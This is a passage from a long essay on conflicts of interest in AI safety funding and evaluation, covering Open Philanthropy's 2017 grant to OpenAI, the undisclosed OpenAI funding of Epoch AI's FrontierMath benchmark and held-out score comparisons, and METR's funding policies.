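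Li's study fits AI safety better than the drug trials do in one respect, because her reviewers had no product to sell. Their tie was a shared research interest, which many safety researchers also have with the grantmakers who fund them. A rule that excluded everyone with such a tie would probably do more harm in AI safety than at the NIH, because the field is small and has fewer qualified replacements.

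But critics of AI evaluators often worry about ties stronger than a citation. Li did not measure the effect of a marriage, a job offer or a shared office. In her model, a large enough personal benefit makes an expert's advice worthless. The committees she studied also had 15–30 permanent members and 10–20 temporary ones, and the NIH averaged their scores, so one biased reviewer could do only limited damage. A small team that evaluates an AI model alone doesn't have that protection.

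Citations cannot reveal a bias that the whole field shares, because scientists who all overrate a line of research will both fund it and cite it. An AI safety study that judged grants by their popularity within the field would have the same problem.

Li also sees a harm that her 3% leaves out. She told the American Economic Association that students from minorities or rural institutions may never enter a field that looks "clubby" from outside. She also told Jessica Love of Kellogg Insight that researchers who expect reviewers to be biased against them may put less effort into their work and their applications. People who are discouraged from applying at all do not appear in the data.

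### What disclosure does to advisers and readers

The most common response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it and let readers decide how much to trust the result. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argued that disclosure can make matters worse. People discount a conflicted adviser's advice less than they should, even when they know about the conflict. The adviser may also exaggerate more after disclosing, either because she feels the warning makes it morally acceptable or because she expects listeners to discount her advice.

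Disclosing a conflict of interest backfires when it increases the adviser's exaggeration by more than it increases the listener's discount. Suppose the right answer is 100, and an adviser who hides her conflict says 110, which the listener believes. If she discloses it, she says 125. The listener takes off 10 and settles on 115, which is further from the truth than 110. If he had taken off 20, he would have settled on 105, and the disclosure would have helped him.

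Later experiments have not settled how often disclosure backfires. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined moral permission and strategic exaggeration as separate causes and again found that disclosure can backfire. In Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, advisers with reputations to protect told clients how much money was in jars of coins, and gained if clients overestimated the amount in one jar. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

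Other experiments have found that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that experiments in which disclosure works well often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Slanted advice would be harder to discount correctly if the adviser believed it. The objection may be right even though Cain was defending his own earlier finding, and the disagreement is still open.

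The findings concern disclosure to the person who receives the advice. They are not a reason to avoid telling an editor or manager who can give the work to someone else, since that person can remove the conflict without guessing how much it matters. For an AI evaluator, the practical danger is that people will treat a line in the report saying that the company paid for the test as a substitute for further safeguards. An evaluator who publishes her data is in a better position than an adviser in a laboratory experiment, because sceptical readers can check her conclusions.

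Disclosure can also lead readers to distrust good work. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues sent 503 specialists in internal medicine summaries of invented clinical trials of three invented drugs, and 269 took part. The researchers randomly varied what each summary disclosed about funding and how rigorous the trial was, changing features such as its size, its blinding and the number of patients who dropped out.

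The doctors recognised rigorous trials and trusted them more. But if a drug company had paid for a trial, they rated it as less rigorous, believed it less and were less willing to prescribe the drug. They trusted NIH-funded trials most. Aaron Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors marked down good and bad industry trials by similar amounts. The trials were hypothetical, so no sponsor could have influenced them, and the experiment measured only the effect of apparent independence.

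This troubled Kesselheim and his colleagues, who thought a trial's rigour should count for more than its funding, the Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reported. Others thought the doctors were right, as NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) indicates in its title. The Cochrane review gives the sceptics some support. If industry studies lean towards the sponsor in ways that standard checks miss, a doctor has reason to trust them a little less even when the visible methods are good. That doesn't settle how much less, and doctors who do this will also trust honest trials less.

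It is also unclear how far the result generalises. The doctors knew that the trials were fictitious and that the study was about funding, which may have drawn their attention to funding. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosing industry funding for a trial of an invented antipsychotic drug made no difference to how reliable or relevant they judged the trial. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure greatly affected their confidence in the conclusions.

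The psychiatrists who received visits from drug company representatives or money from drug companies found the trial more credible, and those with more scientific experience found it less credible. The ties may have made them more trusting, or more trusting doctors may have been more willing to accept visits and money. Either way, people who have a tie themselves may be poor judges of how it looks to others. An AI safety researcher whose friends work at Anthropic may see nothing odd in an evaluator having the same friends, while an outsider would want to know about those friendships.

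### Studies of AI research itself

Studies of AI research have so far been better at counting ties than at measuring their effects. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that the share of AI papers with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020. The citation impact of industry-funded papers grew, and their reference lists were more insular and favoured recent work more. Top AI conferences also engaged more with industry-funded research than with other research.

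These measure attention, not whether a paper's findings suited the company that paid. Companies may fund researchers who were already successful, or supply the computing power that makes a widely cited result possible. The insularity is more relevant to independence, because if industry-funded researchers rely mainly on a narrow set of earlier work, an error in that work could spread through many papers that seem to confirm one another.

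*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) finds a conflict of interest in one in three peer-reviewed papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The paper does not treat such a conflict as a fault in itself, and it leaves open how conflicts affect research in the long term.

A conflict found in a third of papers could still be strong evidence of bias. Suppose a fifth of the papers are biased, as in the earlier invented field. If every biased paper has a conflict, so do about 17% of the unbiased ones, and the likelihood ratio is 6. If conflicts are equally common in biased and unbiased papers, the ratio is 1. To learn which figure is closer to the real ratio, someone would have to compare the papers' findings with an independent measure of the truth.

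Even the counts depend on researchers reporting their ties, and *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) presents evidence that many do not. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received funding or fellowships from the company, so outsiders can check disclosures against that list. In several papers, authors disclosed industry funding and then declared that they had no competing interests. Some academics with substantial funding from a company also edited or reviewed research relevant to that company.

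The paper's explanation is that researchers probably see these ties as unimportant to their choices. That would fit the findings on the Dutch psychiatrists, and it would make concealment weaker evidence of bias than in a field where everyone knew the rules.

According to the same paper, journals routinely exempt industry research from the ethics approval they require of other scientists, so companies can publish studies that independent researchers could not ethically repeat to check the results. In Gujarat, the researchers could measure how often auditors lied only because a second team could visit the same plants and take the same samples. A similar measurement for AI evaluators would need two teams, paid by different sources, to test the same version of a model, and the company would have to give both teams access.

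## Grants between people who are close: Open Philanthropy and OpenAI

The ties behind Open Philanthropy's March 2017 grant to OpenAI were much closer than the citation links Li studied. Open Philanthropy disclosed the ties at the time, so outsiders can examine what they might have influenced.

### The grant and the board seat

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years for general support. Under the terms in the funder's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

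Open Philanthropy made this larger proposal after OpenAI asked about money for safety research. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs* quotes a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which Karnofsky said that part of the grant was getting a board seat for a few years to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial time.

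At the end of the grant page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

These ties could have affected the decision most directly through advice. Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with a leading AI developer, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It did not name these advisers. If they included Amodei and Christiano, both were advising on a very large grant to their own employer. Open Philanthropy also did not say on the page whether Karnofsky took part in the final decision.

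Open Philanthropy thought existing relationships would help the two organisations communicate. It also hoped to learn from OpenAI's leaders because their assumptions and biases probably differed from its own. But its director was living with two of OpenAI's researchers, so he probably already knew how people there thought.

The ties may have mattered more after the grant than before it. As a director, Karnofsky had to oversee safety work at an organisation that employed his housemates, one of whom would soon be his brother-in-law. He may have found it harder to criticise them, but he may also have heard about problems sooner than a stranger would. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a defender of the grant who had discussed it with Karnofsky wrote that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. The defender named no specific decision that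 Karnofsky had changed, and was unsure what people could legally share.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei married in August 2017, according to his Wikipedia biography, *Holden Karnofsky*. In late 2020 she and her brother left OpenAI with other early employees to found Anthropic. Mathews and Goldman (2025) report in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* that the group left partly because they thought OpenAI was becoming too commercial and neglecting safety research. Karnofsky gave up his OpenAI board seat in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife had helped launch a competitor.

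He stayed at Open Philanthropy until April 2024, according to an editor's note on Karnofsky (2016), *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*. So for about three years, a leader of the field's largest funder was married to the president of a company whose models and policies the field studies. This conflict was stronger than the one in 2017, because OpenAI had been a nonprofit, whereas Anthropic's success could make his household rich.

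Karnofsky next went to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. There he wrote about the principles behind voluntary commitments such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's protocols for managing the risks of powerful models, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on that policy. Anthropic did not announce the hire but confirmed it to Mathews and Goldman, and said he reported to the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan.

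The marriage adds little to the reasons for treating his work at Anthropic as the company's own view, since nobody expects an employee to be independent of their employer. It matters more for his work at Carnegie and as a funder, where readers and applicants might have expected a judgement from outside the industry.

### What Open Philanthropy requires of its grantmakers

A year before the OpenAI grant, Karnofsky (2016) argued in *Hits-based giving* that a funder should accept many failures in return for a few very large successes. He listed principles that he thought sound for most decisions but wrong for this kind of giving, including putting extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest and intellectual bubbles. This suggests that Open Philanthropy tolerated close ties as a matter of policy, rather than merely overlooking them in OpenAI's case.

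Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* similarly argues that ruling out applicants whom staff know personally would mean missing some of its best opportunities. Investigators must instead disclose relevant relationships to the people who approve grants. Until August 2017, Open Philanthropy also published many of these relationships. It then stopped doing so by default and removed most of the old disclosures from its website, because some seemed to invade the privacy of staff and grantees unnecessarily. It kept a few that people had already discussed publicly or that readers needed in order to understand a grant.

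According to a later summary of Open Philanthropy's internal conflict-of-interest policy, each grant investigator keeps a list of family members, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests that might overlap with their grants, and updates it at least once a year. The legal team reviews the list and decides which conflicts are material. For each of these, it chooses a remedy, which may be disclosure to the other approvers, an independent review of the grant, or recusal. The choice depends on how strong the conflict is, how likely it is to cause bias or look unfair, and whether another suitable reviewer is available.

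This process is stricter than publishing two sentences at the bottom of a grant page, because someone other than the investigator decides what to do about the tie. But outsiders can't tell how often the legal team requires recusal, and someone reading about a grant like OpenAI's today might never learn about the shared house.

### A draft that listed the relationships

The Long-Term Future Fund considered telling the public much more. Habryka (2020), one of its part-time managers, posted a draft conflict policy on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *Request for Feedback*. It sorted ties roughly as follows:

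| Tie between a fund manager and an applicant | What the draft required |
|---|---|
| Romantic or sexual relationship, current or ended within the past year | Recusal |
| Close family relationship | Recusal |
| Substantial relationship that ended more than a year ago | Publication if the manager votes and the fund makes the grant |
| The applicant is a partner of the manager's partner | Same |
| Shared home | Same |
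| A partner or very close friend of the manager works for the applicant or receives money from them | Same |
| Close friendship, or a significant joint project | Disclosure but no recusal |
| Ordinary friendship | Nothing |

The draft suggested counting a past relationship as substantial if it involved more than three dates or lasted over two weeks, and a friendship as close if the two people spent about four hours a month together, alone or in a small group. It also encouraged managers to consider disclosing other things, such as a history of conflict with the applicant, a large favour, or drugs they had taken together.

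Under this draft, Karnofsky would probably have had to disclose publicly that he shared a house with OpenAI employees, as Open Philanthropy did, but could still have voted. The family tie is harder to classify, since the grant went to OpenAI and not to Amodei personally. A companion policy, also in draft, treated any organisation that employed a manager's close relative or partner as the manager's own, and barred managers from proposing grants to their own organisations. It would have stopped Karnofsky from proposing the grant only if a fiancée's brother counted as a close relative.

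Ambiguities like that are one reason to write detailed rules. Habryka also drew on his own experience. He said romantic relationships had led to more than half of the abuses of power he had seen arise from conflicts of interest, and that the institutions' general policies had done almost nothing about them. He offered to share the details only in private, so readers could not check this. He also suspected that professional language often serves to limit accountability, and said that as a donor he would be excited to see a policy this concrete.

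Several readers thought the detail would mislead donors. One pointed out that other institutions may have the same conflicts but describe them as "important social relationships". A fund that mentions drugs and partners' partners then looks stranger than it is. Precise thresholds can also send unwanted messages. If managers must disclose every close friendship, a manager who doesn't disclose one signals to that friend, and everyone else, that they aren't very close.

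Some of this disagreement goes away if a fund writes two documents, a general one for donors and a specific one for managers. Habryka thought that reasonable, although he still wanted the public version to be more concrete than GiveWell's. Several commenters also objected to publishing people's past relationships, because people might feel pressured to reveal them or might not apply at all. Under the draft, a manager could avoid disclosing a relationship by stepping aside, since the fund did not generally publish recusals.

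Another commenter proposed that managers tell someone else in the organisation about any tie that might worry a reasonable person. That colleague would choose a remedy and keep a private record. The Australian Public Service uses a similar system, and Open Philanthropy in effect does too. This kind of system protects privacy well, but donors have to trust whoever keeps the record. A critic of Open Philanthropy's secrecy noted that the organisation mainly advises a few donors who can presumably ask to see private details, while the Long-Term Future Fund raises money from people who cannot.

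### Favouritism and the cost of recusal

Critics within effective altruism have complained that safety funding goes to people grantmakers know. One argued that a close connection to Open Philanthropy's staff seemed almost necessary for an organisation working on technical alignment, and that living in the San Francisco Bay Area seemed necessary too. Open Philanthropy's public grants contradict the stronger version of this claim. In 2021 and 2022, its technical safety grants of $1 million or more included $14.4 million for professors at many universities and $20.1 million for Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Christiano's Alignment Research Center received only $265,000.

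A grant to a university can still involve favouritism, since grantmakers have friends there too. A fair test for it would need the rejected applications, which Li had for the NIH. The Long-Term Future Fund did not publish its rejections or even the names of applicants. Habryka acknowledged that this left many decisions without accountability, but he had no remedy.

The draft's critics wanted much more recusal. Some doubted that anyone could judge a housemate or a former partner fairly, especially one who badly needed the money. Habryka replied that only one or two of the fund's managers usually knew enough to assess a given project, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. The managers all worked part-time and could spend at most an hour together on each grant. If the expert stepped aside, the others would either reject a good project or take the expert's word for it, in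 which case their votes would only look independent. He preferred to seek more outside references and to give the conflicted manager's vote less weight.

Some of his critics answered that a recused manager could still describe the project to the others and leave them to vote. This would change little unless the others could ask good questions and check the answers, rather than simply trust their colleague. The fund's parent organisation, EA Funds, later adopted an interim policy closer to the critics' view. Managers with a close tie would by default not discuss or vote on a grant, although colleagues could still ask for their opinion. In one example in the policy, an applicant lived with the only person knowledgeable about the relevant area of research. If no other good grantmaker could handle the application, the fund might consult its trustees and then make the grant anyway.

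The lack of qualified reviewers is partly the result of choices by Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, which decided how many people would examine each grant and where to find them. One commenter on *Request for Feedback* suggested recruiting managers with fewer social and romantic ties to the Bay Area, and another wanted more resources for assessing grants so that a stricter policy would have fewer drawbacks. Habryka replied that he was already the only manager living in the Bay Area. Distance reduces conflicts of interest involving housemates and partners, but people who live far apart can still be close friends or share the same views.

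The social circle can change too, though funders have less control over it. The Berkeley circle is so closed that, if Open Philanthropy had refused every grant that involved a personal tie, some of its grantmakers would have had to avoid dating almost anyone they knew. Funders could support more groups elsewhere, or let people in other cities award some of the money. The second approach would fail if funders chose the same well-connected people.

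How much recusal is practical for a funder also depends on the size of the grant. Several days of an outsider's time might cost too much for a $20,000 grant to an individual, but not for a $30 million grant. *Does Open Philanthropy have a public document regarding* quotes a policy from the period when Open Philanthropy was part of GiveWell. That policy already counted a transaction's relative size among the factors that could make a conflict material. The argument from scarcity has also weakened since 2017. Coefficient has a larger staff, so it can more often find a colleague without the tie, although that colleague may have many of the same friends as the person who has it.

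### Which ties were rare, and whether one decided the grant

Disclosed ties were common among Open Philanthropy's early AI grants. Issa Rice, writing as riceissa (2017), listed Open Philanthropy's grants up to August 2017 and marked those with a published relationship disclosure. Six of the 11 grants on AI risk (55%) had one, compared with 20 of the other 191 grants (about 10%). The true shares of grants with ties may be higher because, as *Why we don’t write in detail about every grant* explains, Open Philanthropy stopped writing in detail about most grants by default in September 2016.

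A tie this common can be only modest evidence of bias. Suppose a fifth of the AI grants were biased, as in the earlier invented field, and every biased grant had a disclosed tie. Learning that a grant had a disclosure would then raise the chance that it was biased from 20% to 37%, the highest possible given the shares of grants that were biased and that had disclosures.

That calculation treats all ties as equal, and the ties to OpenAI were unusually close. Karnofsky's name appears in the disclosures for only 3 of the 202 grants, according to another of riceissa's tables. The OpenAI grant was the largest on the list and made up 69% of the money for AI risk. It involved a planned marriage into a researcher's family, a shared home, advisers who worked for the recipient and a board seat for the funder's director. Probably few grants anywhere have had all four. Their rarity alone does not show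 bias, but the family tie and the shared home gave Karnofsky personal reasons to want good relations with people at OpenAI, which would justify recusal under many professional rules.

No public evidence shows that any of these ties decided the grant. Open Philanthropy relied most heavily on its advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind were the leading organisations of their kind, and that judgement turned out to be right. It had few other candidates. It thought a third company, Vicarious, might qualify but knew too little about its research to be confident. A funder with no friends at OpenAI could also have chosen to fund it if it wanted a board seat at a leading developer. Open Philanthropy's judgement that such a seat would make AI safer is more doubtful, and Karnofsky and his housemates may have influenced one another on that question long before anyone proposed a grant.

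People also disagree about how much difference the grant made. The defender in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* thought OpenAI would certainly have started without it, and would probably just have raised its next round sooner. A critic replied that research success is partly luck, and compared it to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1% chance of a winner each time. Thirty draws would give OpenAI a 26% chance of at least one winner if it had no other money. If it already had money for 100 draws, thirty more would raise its chance from 63% to 73%. If it had the full $1 billion that its original funders had said they might give, thirty more would make almost no difference. The defender rejected the analogy, arguing that investors often back a research company on smaller signs of progress.

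A better test of whether the ties mattered would be to show the original proposal and the advisers' written comments to reviewers who knew nobody at OpenAI, and ask if they would have offered the same money on the same terms. They would have to judge the proposal by what people knew in 2017, before OpenAI became famous.

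## OpenAI's undisclosed funding of the FrontierMath benchmark

Open Philanthropy published its director's ties to OpenAI alongside the grant. But when Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI progress, launched the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, it did not say that OpenAI had paid for it. The benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models, consists of original mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, and Epoch kept them unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in training.

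On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, where no earlier model had scored more than 2%. Epoch added a footnote to its paper the same day thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch did not tell the contributing mathematicians about OpenAI's funding, and many still did not know in January 2025, when an Epoch contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch had told contributors not to email about the problems or write them up in online editors, to keep them confidential. The contractor thought most contributors believed that only Epoch would hold the questions and answers.

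### What OpenAI paid for and could see

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It could see all the problems and solutions except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the score, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI's competitors therefore had no equivalent access. Epoch did not say how much OpenAI paid. One reader of the LessWrong post estimated from Epoch's job adverts that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

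OpenAI's promise not to train models on the problems was what Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, called "a verbal agreement". Several readers urged him to get it in writing. A contributing mathematician replied that a written agreement would be little reassurance, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept its promise, and developers often train on test data without noticing.

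A company can also benefit from a benchmark without training on it. Its researchers might build many small experimental models, test each one on the problems and keep the design that scores best. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". The contractor, who had repeated a rumour that OpenAI used the problems for validation, accepted that the rumour was wrong if McAleese was right. Another reader thought the timing supported McAleese's denial, since work on the problems had begun only around September and OpenAI announced o3 in December.

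### What the contract forbade Epoch to say

Besiroglu replied to the contractor that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing who funded the benchmark and that OpenAI had access to much of it. Epoch AI later said the restriction was narrower. By its account, it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly, asked for it before the November launch, and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch also said the contract had always allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

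These accounts are compatible if the contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI but not from saying that a company was paying. Besiroglu said Epoch had told some mathematicians that it had company funding, without naming the company, but had not done so systematically. The contract therefore explains only part of Epoch's silence. One reader suspected Epoch had avoided the subject because some mathematicians would have refused to take part. The contractor thought poor coordination was also possible, since the staff who recruited mathematicians may not have known the details of the deal. No public evidence shows which explanation is right.

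Epoch admitted that it should have insisted on being open with contributors as a condition of the deal. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly.

### Comparing seen and unseen problems

A held-out set consists of test problems that the tester withholds from a model's developer. If the model has learned the answers to the problems its developer has, it should score higher on those than on held-out problems of equal difficulty. Scores of 25% on the developer's problems and 10% on the held-out ones, for example, would suggest an unfair advantage, while similar scores on both would suggest real ability.

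The comparison works only if the two groups are equally hard. According to Montti in Search Engine Journal, Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that Epoch would choose the held-out problems at random from a larger set produced in the usual way. Random choice makes the groups equally hard on average, but small groups can still differ by luck. If a model could solve a quarter of all such problems, its scores on groups of 237 and 53 problems would differ by chance by up to about 13 percentage points in 95% of tests, so the comparison could easily miss a modest unfair advantage.

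Glazer also said that OpenAI would have "zero prior exposure" to the held-out problems and that the test would be "airtight". Besiroglu described the set as already existing and unseen by OpenAI, although Glazer was saying at the time that Epoch was still developing it. Epoch then announced that OpenAI would receive the statements of these problems without the solutions. That prevents a model from memorising Epoch's answers, but OpenAI could still pay mathematicians to solve the problems. Comparing scores on seen and held-out problems would also fail to detect the kind of guidance that McAleese denied. If OpenAI used the benchmark to choose better training methods, its models might improve equally on both sets. The score would then reflect real ability, though OpenAI would have had help that its competitors lacked.

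### Epoch's own test of o3

Epoch published its own o3 result on 18 April 2025 (TechRepublic, *OpenAI’s o3*). The model solved about 10% of the problems (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10*).

The two scores came from different models under different conditions. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI's technical staff told viewers that the company had optimised the released o3 for cost and everyday usefulness, so it might perform differently from the version demonstrated in December. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three more possible reasons for the difference in scores. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, the software that lets a model run code and organise its work. It may have given the model more computing time for each problem. It also tested the model on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used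 290.

OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems, so a model that had memorised them should have done well in Epoch's test. The score of 10% is therefore mild evidence that the released model had not memorised them, and the drop from 25% is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. The low score doesn't show whether the December model had an advantage, because Epoch's explanation of the result gives no separate score for o3 on held-out problems.

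Epoch has published such scores for later OpenAI models. Most come from Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that OpenAI also commissioned and that is harder than the original set, Tiers 1–3. Two of the 50 problems are public. OpenAI has the statements and solutions for 28 of the other 48, and Epoch withholds both for the remaining 20. Epoch AI published the figures for GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, for GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

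| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch held them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI had not seen, the opposite of what an unfair advantage would produce. Epoch AI found "no evidence of over-fitting" in the GPT-5.2 Pro result. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but Epoch found neither this gap nor the model's Tier 4 gap statistically significant.

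The Tier 4 results are less reassuring if the held-out problems are easier, because that could hide an advantage OpenAI's models had on the other problems. The two groups may well differ in difficulty, because a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if they were equally hard. Epoch could check this by testing a model from Google, which has seen neither group. If Google's model had a similar gap, OpenAI's access probably made little difference to the scores. The three posts give separate scores for the two groups only for OpenAI's models.

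### A hidden payment from the company being tested

Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists about $13.2 million in grants from Open Philanthropy by January 2025. OpenAI's payment was probably much smaller, but it gave more reason for concern than a grant from such a common funder. OpenAI paid for a specific test of its own products, got privileged access to the questions and kept its involvement secret until it had a record score to announce. A tie like that can be strong evidence of bias, and some evaluators refuse company money partly to avoid such doubts.

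OpenAI's contract required the secrecy, so it reflects more on OpenAI than on Epoch. Epoch had asked to disclose the funding before the launch, which people trying to hide a bias seldom do. OpenAI also ran the test that produced the 25.2% score itself. When Epoch ran its own test, it published a score less than half as high as the one OpenAI had advertised. This doesn't excuse Epoch's failure to tell contributors what the contract allowed, but it is evidence against the idea that the money made Epoch lenient.

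Nobody has shown that the December score was false. Glazer believed it was genuine, partly because he thought OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results, but he said that Epoch could not vouch for it without an independent test. The incentive argument is weak, since OpenAI used the score to promote o3. Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that the AI critic Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and accused the company of making itself look closer to human-level AI than it was. Marcus also asked OpenAI to explain what access it had and how it had used that access. His questions were reasonable, but they were not evidence that OpenAI had cheated.

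The concealment did harm even if the score was right. Mathematicians had no chance to decide whether they wanted to work for OpenAI. Some may have accepted lower pay because they thought they were helping a charity-funded project, and some of those worried about AI risk probably thought they were building a warning system rather than something a developer could use to improve its models. Readers of the November paper could not take OpenAI's access into account either. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a review of how language models handle mathematics, still describes the o3 result as "somewhat controversial" because of the funding and access, and its readers may never have seen Epoch's clarification.

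### Epoch's disclosures since 2025

Epoch now states on its FrontierMath results pages that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Its *Funders* page lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and commits Epoch to disclosing all research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Epoch also discloses there that it invests some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares. The page gives amounts for most donations but not for company contracts, so readers can't tell how much Epoch depends on OpenAI. Epoch may also leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

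Epoch did some later work on better terms. Epoch AI says that when xAI paid for a test of its model Grok 4 in 2025, Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. It published a Tier 4 score of 2% and warned that connection errors had affected eight of the 48 problems. For Google's AI co-mathematician, a system that works on research problems, Epoch's staff entered the questions and collected the answers themselves, so the developers never saw them. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, a record at the time. Google thus beat OpenAI on a benchmark that OpenAI owned, although the comparison was unequal because Google's system had no limit on computing.

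Epoch also began FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved math problems. Companies can pay to use the programs that check proposed solutions, and Epoch AI promises on its *FrontierMath* page to grant access uniformly and never exclusively. OpenAI and other companies have paid for work on these programs, but competitors should be able to buy any access OpenAI has to this benchmark.

The original benchmark still depends partly on OpenAI, which was Epoch's client for an audit of the FrontierMath data in 2026. That June, Epoch released a second version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Such corrections can change which company leads. When Epoch fixed two faulty Tier 4 problems that January, only OpenAI's models gained. That may simply reflect their strength, since for one of the problems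 Epoch retested every model that had scored above 10%, whoever made it. But most of the problems are private, so outsiders cannot check whether the corrections were fair.

In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported a 98% score on Tier 4. If that score covers all 41 private problems in the second version, the model missed only one. It must then also have solved nearly all the held-out problems, so access to the others could have added very little to its score.

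## METR's money, company access and published findings

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests AI companies' models or reviews their safety claims. Epoch took OpenAI's money and accepted limits on what it could disclose, but METR refuses payment from the AI companies it evaluates. It still needs those companies to show it unreleased models and internal records for much of its work, and a company that dislikes the results can stop cooperating.

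### Donors and company money

METR relies mainly on donations. Its first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR's share was about $17 million of the $38 million for a joint project with RAND to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months (METR's *Updates*). Donors may pay these commitments over several years, so the total is not METR's yearly income.

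METR names many of its other supporters on its website, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Britain's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives money from Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds and on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so it shares several funders with the rest of the field. The list does not include Coefficient Giving. It also gives no amounts, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether METR could do without its largest donor. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of people losing control of AI systems.

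METR's donors, like other AI safety donors, might also bias the work they fund, though probably towards finding danger. METR warns in its mission statement that humanity could lose control of systems more capable than people. A critic could point to METR's circumstances to suspect it of either leniency or alarmism, but would need evidence from its findings to support either suspicion.

METR now also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR said it was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. People whose wealth depended on the companies could therefore have supplied almost half of METR's budget. METR's fundraising page on the donation site every.org, titled *METR*, and METR's *Why donate?* both include the ban, but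 neither gives its start date.

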